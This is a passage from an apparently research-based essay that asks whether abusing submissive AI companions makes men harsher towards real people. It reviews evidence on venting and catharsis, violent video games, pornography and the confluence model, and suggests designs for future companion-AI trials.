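People adjust their behaviour to the situation. Boxers, for example, can hit people in the ring without doing so at home. Guingrich and Graziano cite research in which people put humanlike AI in its own category, between machine and human, and they could have separate rules for treating it. If so, habits formed with AI should rarely carry over to people when it is obvious who is a person, and more often when it is not, as in a customer service chat where an employee takes over from a bot. Young children may find the distinction harder. In the study of families with voice assistants, children aged five to seven believed that the device had thoughts and feelings.

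Attitudes can also change without much effect on behaviour. Manoli and Pauketat, who reviewed research on moral spillover for the Sentience Institute, describe a meta-analysis of many studies on environmental behaviour. People who did one thing for the environment were more likely to intend to do others, but did not necessarily do them. A companion might similarly change how a man answers a questionnaire about women without changing how he treats them.

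Some users might copy the companion's manners, and many of them would then treat other people better. Guingrich and Graziano cite a study in which Replika users' writing style became more like their chatbot's. Manoli and Pauketat report an experiment in which people who had interacted with a more prosocial robot gave more to other people. If imitation is the stronger influence, a man whose AI girlfriend always apologises should apologise more himself.

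A companion could also take abuse that would otherwise go to a person. While a man is shouting at a chatbot, he is not shouting at his wife, even if he ends up just as angry. *Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame?* (Bushman, 2002) quotes a Missouri billboard that applied the same idea to household objects: "Hit a Pillow, Hit a Wall, But Don't Hit Your Kids!" If replacement works, incidents at home should become rarer while he uses the companion and more common again when he loses access to it. The number of hours he spends abusing the chatbot would not be enough to show this, because some of that abuse might never have been aimed at a person.

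### Whether venting relieves anger

Supporters of venting claim that attacking something harmless uses up anger, a theory known as catharsis. Guingrich and Graziano call the hoped-for result "relief" and contrast it with "practice", in which people who treat an AI badly go on to treat people worse. They also describe a proposal by the designer Michal Luria and colleagues to build robots for people to vent on. They theorize that a target that reacts as if hurt gives more relief than a pillow. One example is a cushion that vibrates harder with every sharp tool the user sticks into it, until the tools fall out.

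Bushman tested catharsis on 600 students. Each wrote a paragraph on abortion and got it back with terrible marks and the comment "This is one of the worst essays I have read!", supposedly from another student. A third of the students then hit a punching bag while thinking about this critic and looking at a photograph they believed showed the critic. Another third hit the bag while thinking about getting fit, and the rest sat quietly for two minutes. All the students then rated their anger and played a game in which they could blast the critic with noise.

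| Group | Anger (possible range 15 to 75) | Aggression (0 is the overall average) |
|---|---|---|
| Sat quietly | 26.25 | -0.21 |
| Hit the bag, thought about fitness | 27.32 | 0.01 |
| Hit the bag, thought about the critic | 29.78 | 0.21 |

Hitting the bag while thinking about the critic made students angrier (d = 0.31) and more aggressive (d = 0.30) than sitting quietly did. Bushman proposes that venting rehearses aggression and keeps angry thoughts active. But students who thought about fitness did not differ significantly on either measure from those who sat quietly, even though they hit the bag more times than the students who thought about the critic. Dwelling on the critic therefore seems to have increased anger and aggression more than the punching did.

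It may therefore matter whom companion users have in mind. All three apps that Diverting Hate tested let a man set up an AI girlfriend to resemble a woman who rejected him. A man who does this is in much the same position as a student punching the bag in front of the critic's picture. Someone who swears at a chatbot with nobody in mind is closer to the fitness group. The experiment does not test replacement, because every student had to face the critic afterwards. It also does not show whether venting makes people more aggressive towards someone who had done nothing to them.

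Later evidence is less damning. *A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal* (Kjærvik and Bushman, 2024) pooled 154 studies with 10,189 participants. It reports effects as g, a version of d that corrects for small samples. Negative values mean less anger and aggression.

| Activity | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Calming activities, such as meditation and deep breathing | -0.63 | -0.82 to -0.43 |
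| Arousing activities, such as jogging and hitting a bag | -0.02 | -0.13 to 0.09 |
| Aggressive activities only | -0.03 | -0.12 to 0.05 |
| Punching or kicking an object only | -0.13 | -0.30 to 0.03 |

On average, then, venting does very little to raise or lower aggression, though the estimate for punching and kicking is based on only seven results. This undercuts both the hope that men will be gentler at home after abusing a chatbot and Guingrich and Graziano's prediction that bullying a chatbot "would only result in increased aggression toward other people".

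The effects of arousing activities varied with who was studied and where. These activities made students angrier and more aggressive (g = 0.33) but had a small calming effect on everyone else (g = -0.18). They also looked worse in laboratories than in everyday settings. Bushman's 2002 experiment tested students in a laboratory, so it may show venting's most harmful effects. Kjærvik and Bushman found only four preregistered results for arousing activities, too few to settle the question.

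Most of this research is about physical activity, such as hitting a punching bag, so it will miss the effect if the companion's apology is what rewards the user. *How Human is AI?* (2026) reports a more relevant experiment, which had some participants blame ChatGPT for poor performance and others praise it. Those who blamed it then wrote more negative emails to a careless subordinate than those who praised it. Blaming ChatGPT therefore looks more like practice at being harsh than like relief, although praise may have made the other participants gentler.

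Complaining to a chatbot about someone else seems to work better than hitting things. In an experiment described by Singapore Management University, people recalled a frustrating encounter and then either talked to Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, or wrote their thoughts in a document. The chatbot reduced anger, frustration and fear more than writing did, but not sadness or stress. Hu (2026), in *Emotional Support through AI*, gave 279 people AI-generated replies and led some to believe a human was helping. Stress and loneliness fell by similar amounts in both groups. But everyone in Hu's experiment vented, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway.

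These were measures of how people felt, and someone who feels better can still treat others worse. A man whose chatbot agrees that his girlfriend is impossible may be calmer when he next sees her but less willing to apologise.

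## What research on violent video games found and where it failed

For almost forty years, psychologists have argued about whether people who practise violence on game characters become more aggressive towards real people, a question much like the one about companion AI. They have run more than a hundred experiments and followed thousands of children over time. They now disagree less about the size of the measured effects than about whether effects so small are meaningful.

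### The General Aggression Model

Most researchers who expected harm worked from the General Aggression Model, which Craig Anderson and Brad Bushman developed around 2002. In this model, someone's personality and situation together affect their thoughts, feelings and level of arousal, which then affect how they interpret and respond to what happens next. Suppose a teenager has just spent half an hour shooting soldiers in a video game, and his brother knocks over his drink. Thoughts of fighting come to mind easily and his heart is still beating fast, so he is more likely to assume his brother did it on purpose, and to shove him.

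According to the model, the player learns a little from each such episode. With repetition, the player rehearses aggressive scripts, comes to expect hostility from others and reacts less to suffering (desensitisation). *Null Effects of Game Violence, Game Difficulty, and 2D:4D Digit Ratio* (Hilgard, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2019) also lists excitation transfer, in which arousal left over from the game intensifies the next emotion. Companions might also change their users through scripts and desensitisation, among other routes.

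The model's two main predictions are that people will be more aggressive just after playing a violent game than after a peaceful one, and that the effect will build up over months and years of play. It does not predict how large either effect will be.

### How laboratories measured aggression

Researchers can't let participants hurt each other, so they measure aggression with substitute tasks. In the noise-blast task, which Bushman also used in his punching-bag experiment, participants believe they are racing an opponent to press a button. Before each round, they set the volume and length of the noise blast the opponent will hear after losing. In the hot-sauce task, participants decide how much chilli sauce another person has to eat, usually someone they've been told dislikes spicy food. Hollingdale and Greitemeyer (2014) used this task in *The Effect of Online Violent Video Games on Levels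 of Aggression*. They had 101 people play either a violent or a neutral game, online or offline, and reported more aggression after the violent one.

It is unclear how well either task represents aggression outside the laboratory. The experimenter permits the aggression, the victim is a stranger, and nobody can retaliate after the session. A participant who turns up the noise may also be trying only to win.

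The noise-blast task also has no standard score, which is a more serious problem. Researchers might average the volume over 25 rounds, use only the first round, multiply volume by duration or count the loudest blasts. In 2014, the psychologist Malte Elson and colleagues scored the same data in several of these ways, and the size and statistical significance of the results changed considerably. Elson later counted more than 150 scoring methods in about 130 publications. A team that tries several methods and reports the one that gives a significant result is more likely to report a false positive, much as if it had measured several outcomes and picked one.

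### The retracted shooting study

Ohio State University's *Video Games Can Teach How to Shoot Guns More Accurately* describes a study by Jodi Whitaker and Bushman, published online in 2012, in which 151 students played one of three games for 20 minutes and then fired 16 Velcro-covered rounds at a mannequin. Those who had played a violent shooter with a pistol-shaped controller hit the head about seven times on average, compared with about two for those who had played Super Mario Galaxy.

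In January 2015, Elson and another psychologist, Patrick Markey, reported irregularities in the data to the university. Retraction Watch's *“Boom, headshot!” Disputed video game paper retracted* reported that the original data were missing. The journal retracted the paper in 2017 with Bushman's agreement. Ohio State found Whitaker guilty of misconduct and revoked her PhD. The university's research integrity officer wrote to Bushman that there was no evidence he had taken part in the manipulation or known about it (Yucel, 2017). Bushman told Retraction Watch that all of a paper's authors share responsibility for it.

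After the critics published documents from the inquiry, Ohio State complained to their universities that they had broken confidentiality. Markey's university cleared him within weeks, but Elson's investigated him for a year, according to Vice's *Two researchers challenged a scientific study about violent video games*.

Bushman then reported a new version of the experiment in *Boom, Headshot!* (2018). Players of a game that rewarded headshots again hit the mannequin's head most often. If that result is right, people carry over a practised way of aiming. The experimenter told everyone to fire, so the study does not show that they become more willing to shoot anyone.

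### What the meta-analyses found

No single study could settle the argument, so both sides turned to meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies. In *Violent video game effects on aggression, empathy, and prosocial behavior* (2010), Anderson and colleagues combined more than 130 research reports with about 130,000 participants. In experiments, violent games increased aggressive behaviour, with an effect size of r = 0.21. They concluded that the games were a causal risk factor for aggression, and some researchers considered the question settled.

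In 2015 Christopher Ferguson, a long-standing sceptic, pooled 101 studies of children and adolescents and found a correlation of only r = 0.06 between video games and aggression. Much of the gap comes from whether the analysis adjusts for other factors, such as sex. Boys play violent games more than girls do and also fight more, so a raw correlation between games and fighting partly reflects sex. Ferguson used correlations that the original researchers had already adjusted for such factors.

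*The Limited Informativeness of Meta-Analyses of Media Effects* (2015) calls this choice unjustified on methodological and theoretical grounds, while *Angry Birds, Angry Children, and Angry Meta-Analysts* defends averaging adjusted correlations if the studies adjusted for similar things. Both positions have some merit. Adjusting for sex removes a distortion, because playing games doesn't change a player's sex. But if violent games lead a boy to choose aggressive friends, adjusting for his friends removes part of the effect researchers want to measure.

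In *The Overestimation of Violent-Video-Game Effects in Experiments*, Hilgard (2016) checked Anderson's data for publication bias, and he published the full reanalysis with Christopher Engelhardt and Jeffrey Rouder the next year. Results from small studies vary more than those from large ones, but without bias they should fall evenly on both sides of the average. Among the experiments Anderson's team had rated best, almost all the statistically non-significant results were missing. Anderson had checked for bias with only one method, which often misses it. With newer corrections, the effect on aggressive behaviour fell from 0.21 to at most 0.15, and possibly to 0.02.

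One of the corrections gave an effect of 0.08. An experiment needs about 960 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, compared with 140 for an effect of 0.21. Four out of five of the "best" experiments had fewer than 140. In a reply written with Sven Kepes, Bushman and Anderson accepted that selective publication had distorted the evidence but argued that the true effect was only modestly smaller than they had reported. The reanalysis left the correlations from surveys mostly intact, though surveys cannot show whether violent games make people more aggressive or aggressive people choose violent games.

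Studies that follow the same children over time can adjust for how aggressive each child was at the start. *Metaanalysis of the Relationship Between Violent Video Game Play and Physical Aggression Over Time* (Prescott, Sargent and Hull, 2018) pooled 24 such studies, which followed over 17,000 participants for between three months and four years. It counted only physical aggression, such as hitting. After adjustment for earlier aggression, playing violent games predicted later aggression with a coefficient of 0.106, which fell to 0.078 when every other available adjustment was included. The meta-analysis found no sign of publication bias.

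In 2019, Maya Mathur and Tyler VanderWeele suggested that the rival camps disagreed less than they thought. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *More Common Ground Than Conflict in Video Game Data*, they examined what share of the effects in each of three major meta-analyses exceeded various sizes, instead of whether the average was statistically significant. In all three, most effects were positive but small. After correcting Anderson's data for publication bias, they put the average effect at 0.14, with about three quarters of effects above 0.10 and a tenth above 0.20. Aaron Drummond and James Sauer objected in *Divergent meta-analyses do not present uniform evidence* that this approach treats the meta-analyses as equally sound when they are not.

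The sceptics Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson averaged the long-term studies themselves in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships...* (2020), after preregistering their method. Across 28 samples with about 21,000 young people, they found an average of r = 0.059, again with no sign of publication bias. They also complained that some figures in Prescott's analysis were higher than in the original studies.

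They then gave each study a point for each of six good practices, such as preregistration, a standardised measure of aggression, or having someone other than the player rate the games. Outside ratings help because an aggressive teenager may describe the same game as more violent than a placid one would. Studies with more good practices found smaller effects, and the higher-scoring ones had an average effect of 0.012, with a confidence interval that included zero. This is the best evidence that the small remaining correlation comes from flawed methods. But the 0.012 comes from an exploratory analysis, and one of the six points was for using measures validated against clinical outcomes such as conduct disorder or arrests. Such measures may be less sensitive to everyday aggression such as shoving.

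Drummond and colleagues also report that studies covering longer periods found slightly smaller effects. This is weak evidence against the theory that harm accumulates, because a longer gap between two questionnaires is not the same as more hours of play.

### Whether a small effect matters

The two camps' estimates are now close together. The table shows them converted to d, but the conversions are approximate, particularly for Prescott's figure, which is a regression coefficient.

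| Analysis | Evidence | Effect | As d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues, 2010 | Experiments | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Hilgard's reanalysis, 2017 | The same experiments, corrected for bias | 0.02 to 0.15 | 0.04 to 0.30 |
| Ferguson, 2015 | Studies of children and adolescents | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Prescott and colleagues, 2018 | Long-term studies, fully adjusted | 0.078 | 0.16 |
| Drummond and colleagues, 2020 | Long-term studies | 0.059 | 0.12 |

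Prescott and colleagues and Drummond and colleagues drew on many of the same studies and got results only 0.02 apart, but Prescott's team saw evidence of harm and Drummond's team concluded that there was no substantive link. Drummond's team had decided in advance to treat anything below r = 0.10 as too small to support the hypothesis, partly because poor measurement and researchers' expectations could easily produce a correlation of that size. They admit that this cutoff is debatable. One reviewer of their paper wanted it at about 0.04 and another at about 0.2.

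Mathur has argued against dismissing small effects, because an influence that reaches millions of people can do a lot of harm in total. If scores follow a bell curve, raising everyone's score by 0.1 standard deviations increases the share of people more than two standard deviations above the old average from 2.3% to 2.9%. That is about a quarter more people, or about 60,000 more in a population of ten million.

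This calculation assumes that everyone shifts by the same amount, but an average can't show whether they do. If one person in ten moved up by one standard deviation and nobody else changed, the average would still rise by 0.1, but the share above the line would reach 3.6%. If only people of below-average aggression moved up, each by 0.2, the average would also rise by 0.1, but the share above the line would stay at 2.3%.

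The scale also has to track serious harm. Someone can pass a questionnaire's threshold for aggression by reporting a few more arguments, and no amount of chilli sauce served to another participant in a lab experiment corresponds to an assault. Most importantly, the games must have caused the shift. If the 0.1 comes from aggressive teenagers exaggerating how violent their games are, the games haven't changed anyone's behaviour, and a larger sample would only measure the same error more precisely.

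Both sides have a valid point. Small effects can matter in large populations, but flawed methods can also produce false small effects more easily than false large ones. Only better studies can distinguish the real effects from the false ones.

### Studies with stronger designs

Przybylski and Weinstein (2019), in *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour*, removed several sources of error. They preregistered their analysis and asked 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds about the games they played. Official age-rating bodies rated the games' violence, and the teenagers' carers reported on their aggression over the past month. Violent play did not predict aggression. But a study of about 1,000 people has only an even chance of detecting a correlation of 0.06, so this result is strong evidence against Anderson's original estimate but very weak evidence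 against Prescott's.

Experiments had a different weakness because violent and peaceful games differ in much more than violence. A fast, competitive shooter may annoy players simply because they keep losing. Hilgard and colleagues therefore made four versions of one shooting game, varying its violence and difficulty independently. They randomly assigned 275 male students to the versions, had an accomplice provoke them, and gave them a chance to retaliate. Neither violence nor difficulty affected how aggressively the students retaliated.

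An experiment with 275 participants would detect an effect of 0.21 more than nine times in ten but an effect of 0.06 only about one time in six.

The longest experiment addressed the complaint that half an hour of play is too little to show an effect. In *Does playing violent video games cause aggression?* (2018), Kühn, Kugler and colleagues had adults play either Grand Theft Auto V, a violent crime game, or The Sims 3, a peaceful life simulation, for two months, while a third group played nothing. The researchers measured aggression, empathy, impulsiveness, mental health and sexist attitudes before the two months of play, straight afterwards and two months later, and found no significant changes.

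However, the trial had only 77 participants, and with about 25 people in each group, a simple comparison can reliably detect only differences of around d = 0.8 or more. Measuring people before and after makes the comparison more sensitive, but not enough to detect an effect of 0.1 or 0.2. *Why do habitual violent video game players believe in the cathartic effects* argues that we should expect some null results when the typical effect is not large. That is fair, but by the same reasoning, if the effect is only 0.1 or 0.2, most of the small experiments that reported positive results should have found nothing too.

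Most studies also rely on players' memories of what they played, so researchers rarely measure the behaviour they are writing about, as Johannes and colleagues (2022) point out. Johannes and colleagues measured how long 1,092 players of Apex Legends and 1,488 players of Outriders spent on these shooters, and asked about aggressive feelings three times, about two weeks apart. PsyPost's *Playing violent video games does not appear to have a meaningful impact on aggression* reports that they found no meaningful effect in either game. However, they did not measure how the players treated other people.

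The newest exchange is about a two-year study of Czech adolescents, whom David Lacko and colleagues questioned every six months from the age of 11. They separated differences between children from changes within each child. Aggressive children may choose to play more violent games than gentle ones do, which would be selection. If the games themselves have an effect, a child should become more aggressive than usual after playing more violent games than usual. Lacko and colleagues found little evidence of this in 2024. Zhaojun Teng and Bushman reanalysed the data in 2026 and argued that the conclusion was unwarranted.

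In June, Lacko, Machackova and Smahel (2026) replied in *Analytical Robustness and Competing Interpretations in Violent Video Game Research* by rerunning the analysis in many different ways. When a teenager named three games, the original team used the score of the most violent one, while Teng and Bushman preferred an average that took playing time into account. Some results changed with the scoring, but no version consistently supported the General Aggression Model. Lacko and colleagues also report errors in Teng and Bushman's averages. For one participant whose games scored 2, 4 and 3, the listed average was 4 instead of 3.

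Their broader complaint is that no result could count against the theory, because increases, decreases and no change in aggression can all be made to fit it. By their account, Teng and Bushman suggest that the games may have done their harm before the study began, and interpret drops in aggression after violent play as a sign of catharsis, an idea the theory's own supporters reject. This is one side's description of a dispute in which it has a stake, but it is right that a theory is very hard to test if it does not say how large an effect should be or when it should appear.

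### What psychologists and the courts concluded

Official positions went further than this evidence supported and were then partly scaled back. In 2013, 230 scholars warned the American Psychological Association in a letter that research on media violence was too inconsistent to support policy statements, as *Prospective Investigation of Video Game Use in Children and Subsequent Conduct Disorder and Depression* recounts. Two years later, an Association task force reported a "consistent relation" between violent games and heightened aggression (quoted in Reason, 2016). The accompanying resolution linked the games to aggression but not to violent crime. According to *Reexamining the Findings of the American Psychological Association’s 2015 Task Force on Violent Media*, many scholars criticised both the confident language and the meta-analysis behind it.

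When the Association revised its resolution in 2020, it still described a small, reliable link between violent games and aggressive outcomes such as yelling and pushing. But it warned that there was not enough evidence to blame the games for violence, and that doing so distracted from other causes. The two resolutions differ more in emphasis than in substance. The revision was mainly meant to stop politicians from taking "aggression," as psychologists use the word, to mean shootings.

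In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court voted seven to two to strike down a California law that banned the sale of violent games to under-18s, with fines of up to $1,000. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that games are protected speech, so the state had to show a direct causal link to harm. The studies California relied on showed correlation at best, and one of the state's own experts had found effects of about the same size from cartoons. Justice Samuel Alito agreed that the law was invalid, because it was too vague, but cautioned against assuming that games are no different from books. In dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer thought the research was good enough for the legislature to act on.

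The judges disagreed partly about who should bear the burden of proof, which research cannot settle. VanderWeele, who believes the effects are real, also opposes censorship. Writing for Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, he argues instead that researchers should make the evidence clear and that producers should know about it when they make decisions.

### Lessons for studies of companions

A trial of companion AI could follow the modified shooting game's design by comparing two versions of the same companion, equally warm and fluent, of which only one objects to insults and ends the conversation if they continue. Comparing a submissive girlfriend app with a word game would repeat the mistake of comparing a shooter with Super Mario Galaxy. Even with matched versions, a companion that ends the conversation is frustrating, and if that frustration makes users snap at other people, the submissive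 version will look harmless or even beneficial. Adding a third version that annoys users in an unrelated way, such as by replying slowly, would help separate the effect of frustration from the effect of compliance.

The trial would also have to be large. If the effect is about as big as the d = 0.12 found in the long-term studies of games, researchers would need roughly 1,100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. With only 50 users, a null result would be almost uninformative and a dramatic positive result would be suspect.

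Researchers should choose one main outcome and one way of scoring it before they start. In *Finding the Middle Ground in Violent Video Game Research* (2015), Markey advises against unstandardised measures. That advice is easier to follow for attitudes than for how someone treats a partner, because standard questionnaires on sexism exist. The partner or a friend could rate the user's behaviour, as carers did in Przybylski and Weinstein's study. Conversation logs, which participants would have to agree to share, could replace users' own accounts of how they treat the companion.

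Theories about companions could also end up explaining any result. If abusive users become harsher toward other people, the explanation can be that they practiced on the companion. If they become gentler, it can be that they vented their anger or copied the companion's manners, and if they don't change, that other people corrected them. Anyone who expects harm should therefore say beforehand which users will change, how, and after how long.

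The size of the effect in games is a poor guide to its size in companions. A teenager who shoots soldiers on a screen practises almost nothing he could do to his brother, whereas a man who insults a companion types sentences he could send to his girlfriend. Bushman's second mannequin experiment is a closer parallel than most of the research on aggression, because the practised action and the later one were very similar. By analogy, a man who has rehearsed cruel replies on a chatbot might find the words faster in a quarrel but be no more likely to start one.

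## Pornography, sexist games and sex dolls

Pornography, sexist games and sex dolls are closer than violent games to what worries people about AI girlfriends. Players of violent games mostly fight soldiers and gangsters, whereas each of these offers a man a woman, or a likeness of one, who is sexually available to him. People also use all of them repeatedly, sometimes for years, but each lacks something that a submissive AI companion has.

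| | What the user does | Personal address | Reward for domination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography | Watches | None | He sees other men get it |
| Sexist games | Controls a character | Little | Depends on the game and how he plays it |
| Sex dolls | Acts on a body | Only what he imagines | The doll never resists |
| Submissive companion | Writes or speaks | Constant | The companion gives in and stays affectionate |

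Dolls come closest to a partner that cannot refuse, but researchers have studied them least. Pornography has decades of research behind it.

### Experiments with heavy exposure to pornography

In the early 1980s, Dolf Zillmann and Jennings Bryant showed students pornographic films every week for six weeks. The heaviest viewers saw nearly five hours in total. The films contained no violence, but the women in them were eager to do whatever any man wanted. Three weeks later, the students read about a rape case and recommended a prison sentence. Among both women and men, those who had seen the most pornography recommended sentences about half as long as those who had seen none. The men who had seen the most also scored higher on a scale of callousness towards women.

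This resembles the argument against compliant companions that constant willingness does harm even without cruelty. But the result proved hard to repeat. In 1988, Daniel Linz, Edward Donnerstein and Steven Penrod had men watch two or five full-length slasher films, nonviolent pornographic films or teenage sex comedies, then judge a re-enacted rape trial. Men who had watched pornography judged it much like men who had watched no films, while those who had watched slasher films had less sympathy for the victim. This doesn't refute Zillmann and Bryant's result, because the two experiments used different films and schedules. Still, Zillmann and Bryant's students had spent six weeks watching pornography for the same researchers who then asked them about rape, and some may have guessed why they were being asked.

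Another early finding more clearly failed to replicate. Men who had looked at nude centrefolds rated their partners as less attractive and reported less love for them, but three larger replications found no such effect in men or women, according to PsyPost (2017). This slightly eases the worry that AI companions will make real partners seem worse by comparison. However, a companion would outdo a partner mainly in patience and attention, rather than only in looks as a centrefold does.

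Viewers also get bored with pornography. When researchers gave young men unrestricted access to it, the men's strong initial interest faded quickly, and new material did not fully revive it. A companion AI writes something new in every conversation and responds to what the user has told it, so it might hold his interest longer.

### What the meta-analyses of pornography found

Surveys cover the pornography that people choose for themselves. *Pornography and attitudes supporting violence against women* (Hald, Malamuth and Yuen, 2010) pooled surveys that measured attitudes such as finding rape or partner violence excusable. It corrected an earlier meta-analysis by Mike Allen and colleagues, who had found a link in experiments but no significant one in surveys. *Pornography, Individual Differences in Risk and Men's Acceptance of Violence Against Women* (Malamuth, Hald and Koss, 2011) gives the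 averages from both meta-analyses.

*A Meta-Analysis of Pornography Consumption and Actual Acts of Sexual Aggression* (Wright, Tokunaga and Kraus, 2016) pooled 22 studies that asked people in seven countries about their behaviour. People who used more pornography reported more sexual aggression, and the link was stronger for verbal aggression, such as pressuring or harassing someone, than for physical aggression. Verbal aggression is also the kind that users could practise on a companion AI by typing.

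| Analysis | Outcome | r | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen and colleagues, experiments | Attitudes | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Hald and colleagues, all pornography | Attitudes | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Hald and colleagues, nonviolent only | Attitudes | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Wright and colleagues | Sexual aggression | 0.28 | 0.58 |

Pornography use correlates more strongly with aggressive behaviour than with these attitudes, which is odd. If pornography made men aggressive only by changing their attitudes, its correlation with aggression should be smaller than its 0.18 correlation with attitudes, because attitudes predict behaviour imperfectly. The studies used different samples and measures, which might explain some of the gap. Another explanation is that something else, such as a high sex drive, leads some people both to use more pornography and to behave more aggressively.

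Ferguson and Hartley were much more sceptical in *Pornography and Sexual Aggression* (2020), a meta-analysis of more than 50 studies, according to Hartley's university (UTSA, 2020). They found no association between nonviolent pornography and sexual aggression, and only a weak one for violent pornography, which could be due to selection. Better-designed studies tended to find smaller effects, and the evidence from studies that followed people over time was particularly weak. Effects were larger in papers with citation bias, where the researchers mostly cited work that supported their own view. Ferguson, a psychologist, also doubted the harm from violent games and reported a similar pattern there.

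Ferguson and Hartley also found that sexual aggression tended to fall where pornography became more available. This is evidence against the idea that pornography causes a large increase in assaults. It is weak evidence about the effect on individual users, since policing, attitudes and much else changed over the same years.

Burnay, Kepes and Bushman (2022) reached the opposite conclusion in *Effects of violent and nonviolent sexualized media on aggression-related thoughts, feelings, attitudes*. They found that exposure to sexualised media, including pornography, was associated with more sexism, more objectification of women and more acceptance of rape myths. The association was again stronger for violent content.

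Pornography probably shifts some attitudes a little in the short term, because random assignment rules out selection in the experiments. The evidence that it makes men commit sexual aggression is much weaker. Publication bias could also have inflated the older averages, as it did for games.

### The confluence model

A small average effect could mean that pornography affects everyone slightly or that it affects a few men a lot. Neil Malamuth's confluence model predicts the second. It describes two sets of characteristics that make men more likely to be sexually aggressive. Hostile masculinity combines distrust and resentment of women with sexual pleasure in dominating them. Impersonal sex is a preference for many partners without commitment. The model predicts that a man who is high in both is at much greater risk than a man who is high in only one, and that heavy pornography use raises his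 risk further but does not raise the risk for a man who is low in both.

Malamuth and colleagues tested this with data from 2,972 male students surveyed in 1984 and 1985 at 32 American colleges and other institutions. They gave each man a score of 1, 2 or 3 for hostile masculinity, depending on whether he was in the bottom quarter, the middle half or the top quarter of the sample. They scored impersonal sex the same way and multiplied the two scores to get a risk score of up to 9. They measured pornography use by how often the men read magazines such as Playboy and Hustler. The table gives the average support for violence against women in each group, in standard deviations from the overall average.

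| Risk score | Men | Never read | Seldom | Somewhat frequently | Very frequently |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | -0.53 | -0.53 | -0.41 | -0.28 |
| 2 | 656 | -0.28 | -0.10 | -0.19 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 378 | -0.22 | -0.12 | 0.16 | -0.07 |
| 4 | 659 | -0.14 | -0.02 | -0.06 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 723 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 9 | 185 | -0.18 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 1.02 |

Across the whole sample, the correlation between reading the magazines and supporting violence was 0.12. Among the men at highest risk, those who read them very frequently scored 1.2 standard deviations higher on support for violence than those who never did. No other group showed a statistically significant difference, as the model predicts.

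The result in the bottom row depends on very few people, however. Only 11 of the high-risk men never read the magazines and only 17 read them very frequently, so the confidence interval for d is wide, from 0.35 to 2.05. The row above it also fits the model poorly. If risk makes men more susceptible, men with a score of 6 should show at least some of the effect, but their attitudes barely varied with how much they read. Men with a score of 4 showed a bigger rise, but it was not significant, perhaps because only 15 of them read the magazines very frequently.

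The same table shows selection, with about 9% of the men at highest risk reading the magazines very frequently, compared with 3% of everyone else. Malamuth and colleagues accept that risk and magazine reading may each influence the other.

Other research supports the model to varying degrees. Vega and Malamuth (2007), in *Predicting sexual aggression*, found that heavy pornography use helped to identify sexually aggressive men only among those already at high risk. The best support comes from an experiment by Hald and Malamuth, because they randomly chose which of their Danish participants saw pornography. The pornography increased support for violence against women only among men low in agreeableness, a personality trait that covers kindness and cooperation. A British government review, *The Relationship between Pornography use and Harmful Sexual Attitudes and Behaviours*, describes a similar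 pattern for hostile sexism. But in the Danish experiment, sexual arousal accounted for much of the change, so the men's attitudes may have returned to normal when the arousal wore off.

Studies of lasting change have given the confluence model less support. In *Testing the Confluence Model*, Kohut, Landripet and Štulhofer (2020) followed 936 boys in Zagreb and 743 in Rijeka from about age 16, surveying them roughly every five months. They asked whether the boys had kissed, touched or done anything sexual with someone who did not want it. Pornography use did not predict later sexual aggression, even among boys high in hostile masculinity and impersonal sex. Hostile masculinity predicted it in Rijeka, but not after the researchers adjusted for traits such as sensation seeking.

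This is a serious challenge to the model, but the study was missing a lot of data. In Zagreb, only about 150 to 230 of the boys answered the questions on sexual experience in any later round. Kohut and colleagues filled in missing answers with statistical estimates. This gave a sexual aggression rate of about 9% to 11%, compared with 3% to 5% among the Zagreb boys who answered. They calculated that they were almost certain to detect an effect as big as earlier studies had reported, but that calculation treats the estimated answers as if the boys had given them. More boys stayed in the Rijeka study, but those with incomplete data had started out more hostile towards women, so the study lost some of the boys most relevant to its question.

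*Testing the Confluence Model Theory of Sexual Aggression* covers 3,482 young men in three samples, two of them Canadian. The researchers did not find the predicted link between pornography use and sexual aggression among high-risk men when they counted all forms of pornography, but they found part of it when they counted only magazines. It is hard to see why magazines would make men aggressive when videos do not. Few young men still use pornographic magazines, so the ones who do may be unusual in other ways.

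How often men use pornography may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Men's internet sex addiction predicts sexual objectification of women* reports that addiction to internet sex predicted objectification even after accounting for how often men used pornography. Saqib and Davidson, in *The Confluence Model of Sexual Aggression*, found that men who used pornography to manage bad moods were more likely to report sexual aggression, but this motive did not strengthen the effects that the confluence model predicts. With AI companions, too, hours of use may matter less than whether a man uses one for amusement or because he is angry.

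The confluence model remains a plausible guess about who might be affected, and if it is right, researchers should test companion AI differently. Suppose a submissive companion raised hostile attitudes by 0.7 standard deviations among the 7% of men at highest risk and had no effect on anyone else. The average would rise by only about 0.05 standard deviations, and a trial would need about 6,300 men in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. A trial that recruited only high-risk men would need about 32 in each group. It would be hard to justify giving such men a product that researchers suspect will make them more hostile, but researchers could recruit men who already use submissive companions and give half of them a version that objects to abuse.

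### Sexist video games

People who play sexist games take part in the action, so evidence about them should be more relevant to companion AI than evidence about people who watch films. In the best-known experiment, published in 2016, Alessandro Gabbiadini and colleagues had 154 Italian high-school students play a video game for 25 minutes. Some played a Grand Theft Auto game, in which players can pay prostitutes for sex and then kill them. Others played Half-Life, which is violent but not sexist, or a game that is neither. The students then answered questions about how men should behave and how much empathy they felt for a girl who had suffered violence.

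Boys who played Grand Theft Auto and identified strongly with its main character held more macho beliefs afterwards, and students with more macho beliefs felt less empathy. The second link is only a correlation, because the researchers randomly assigned the games but not the beliefs.

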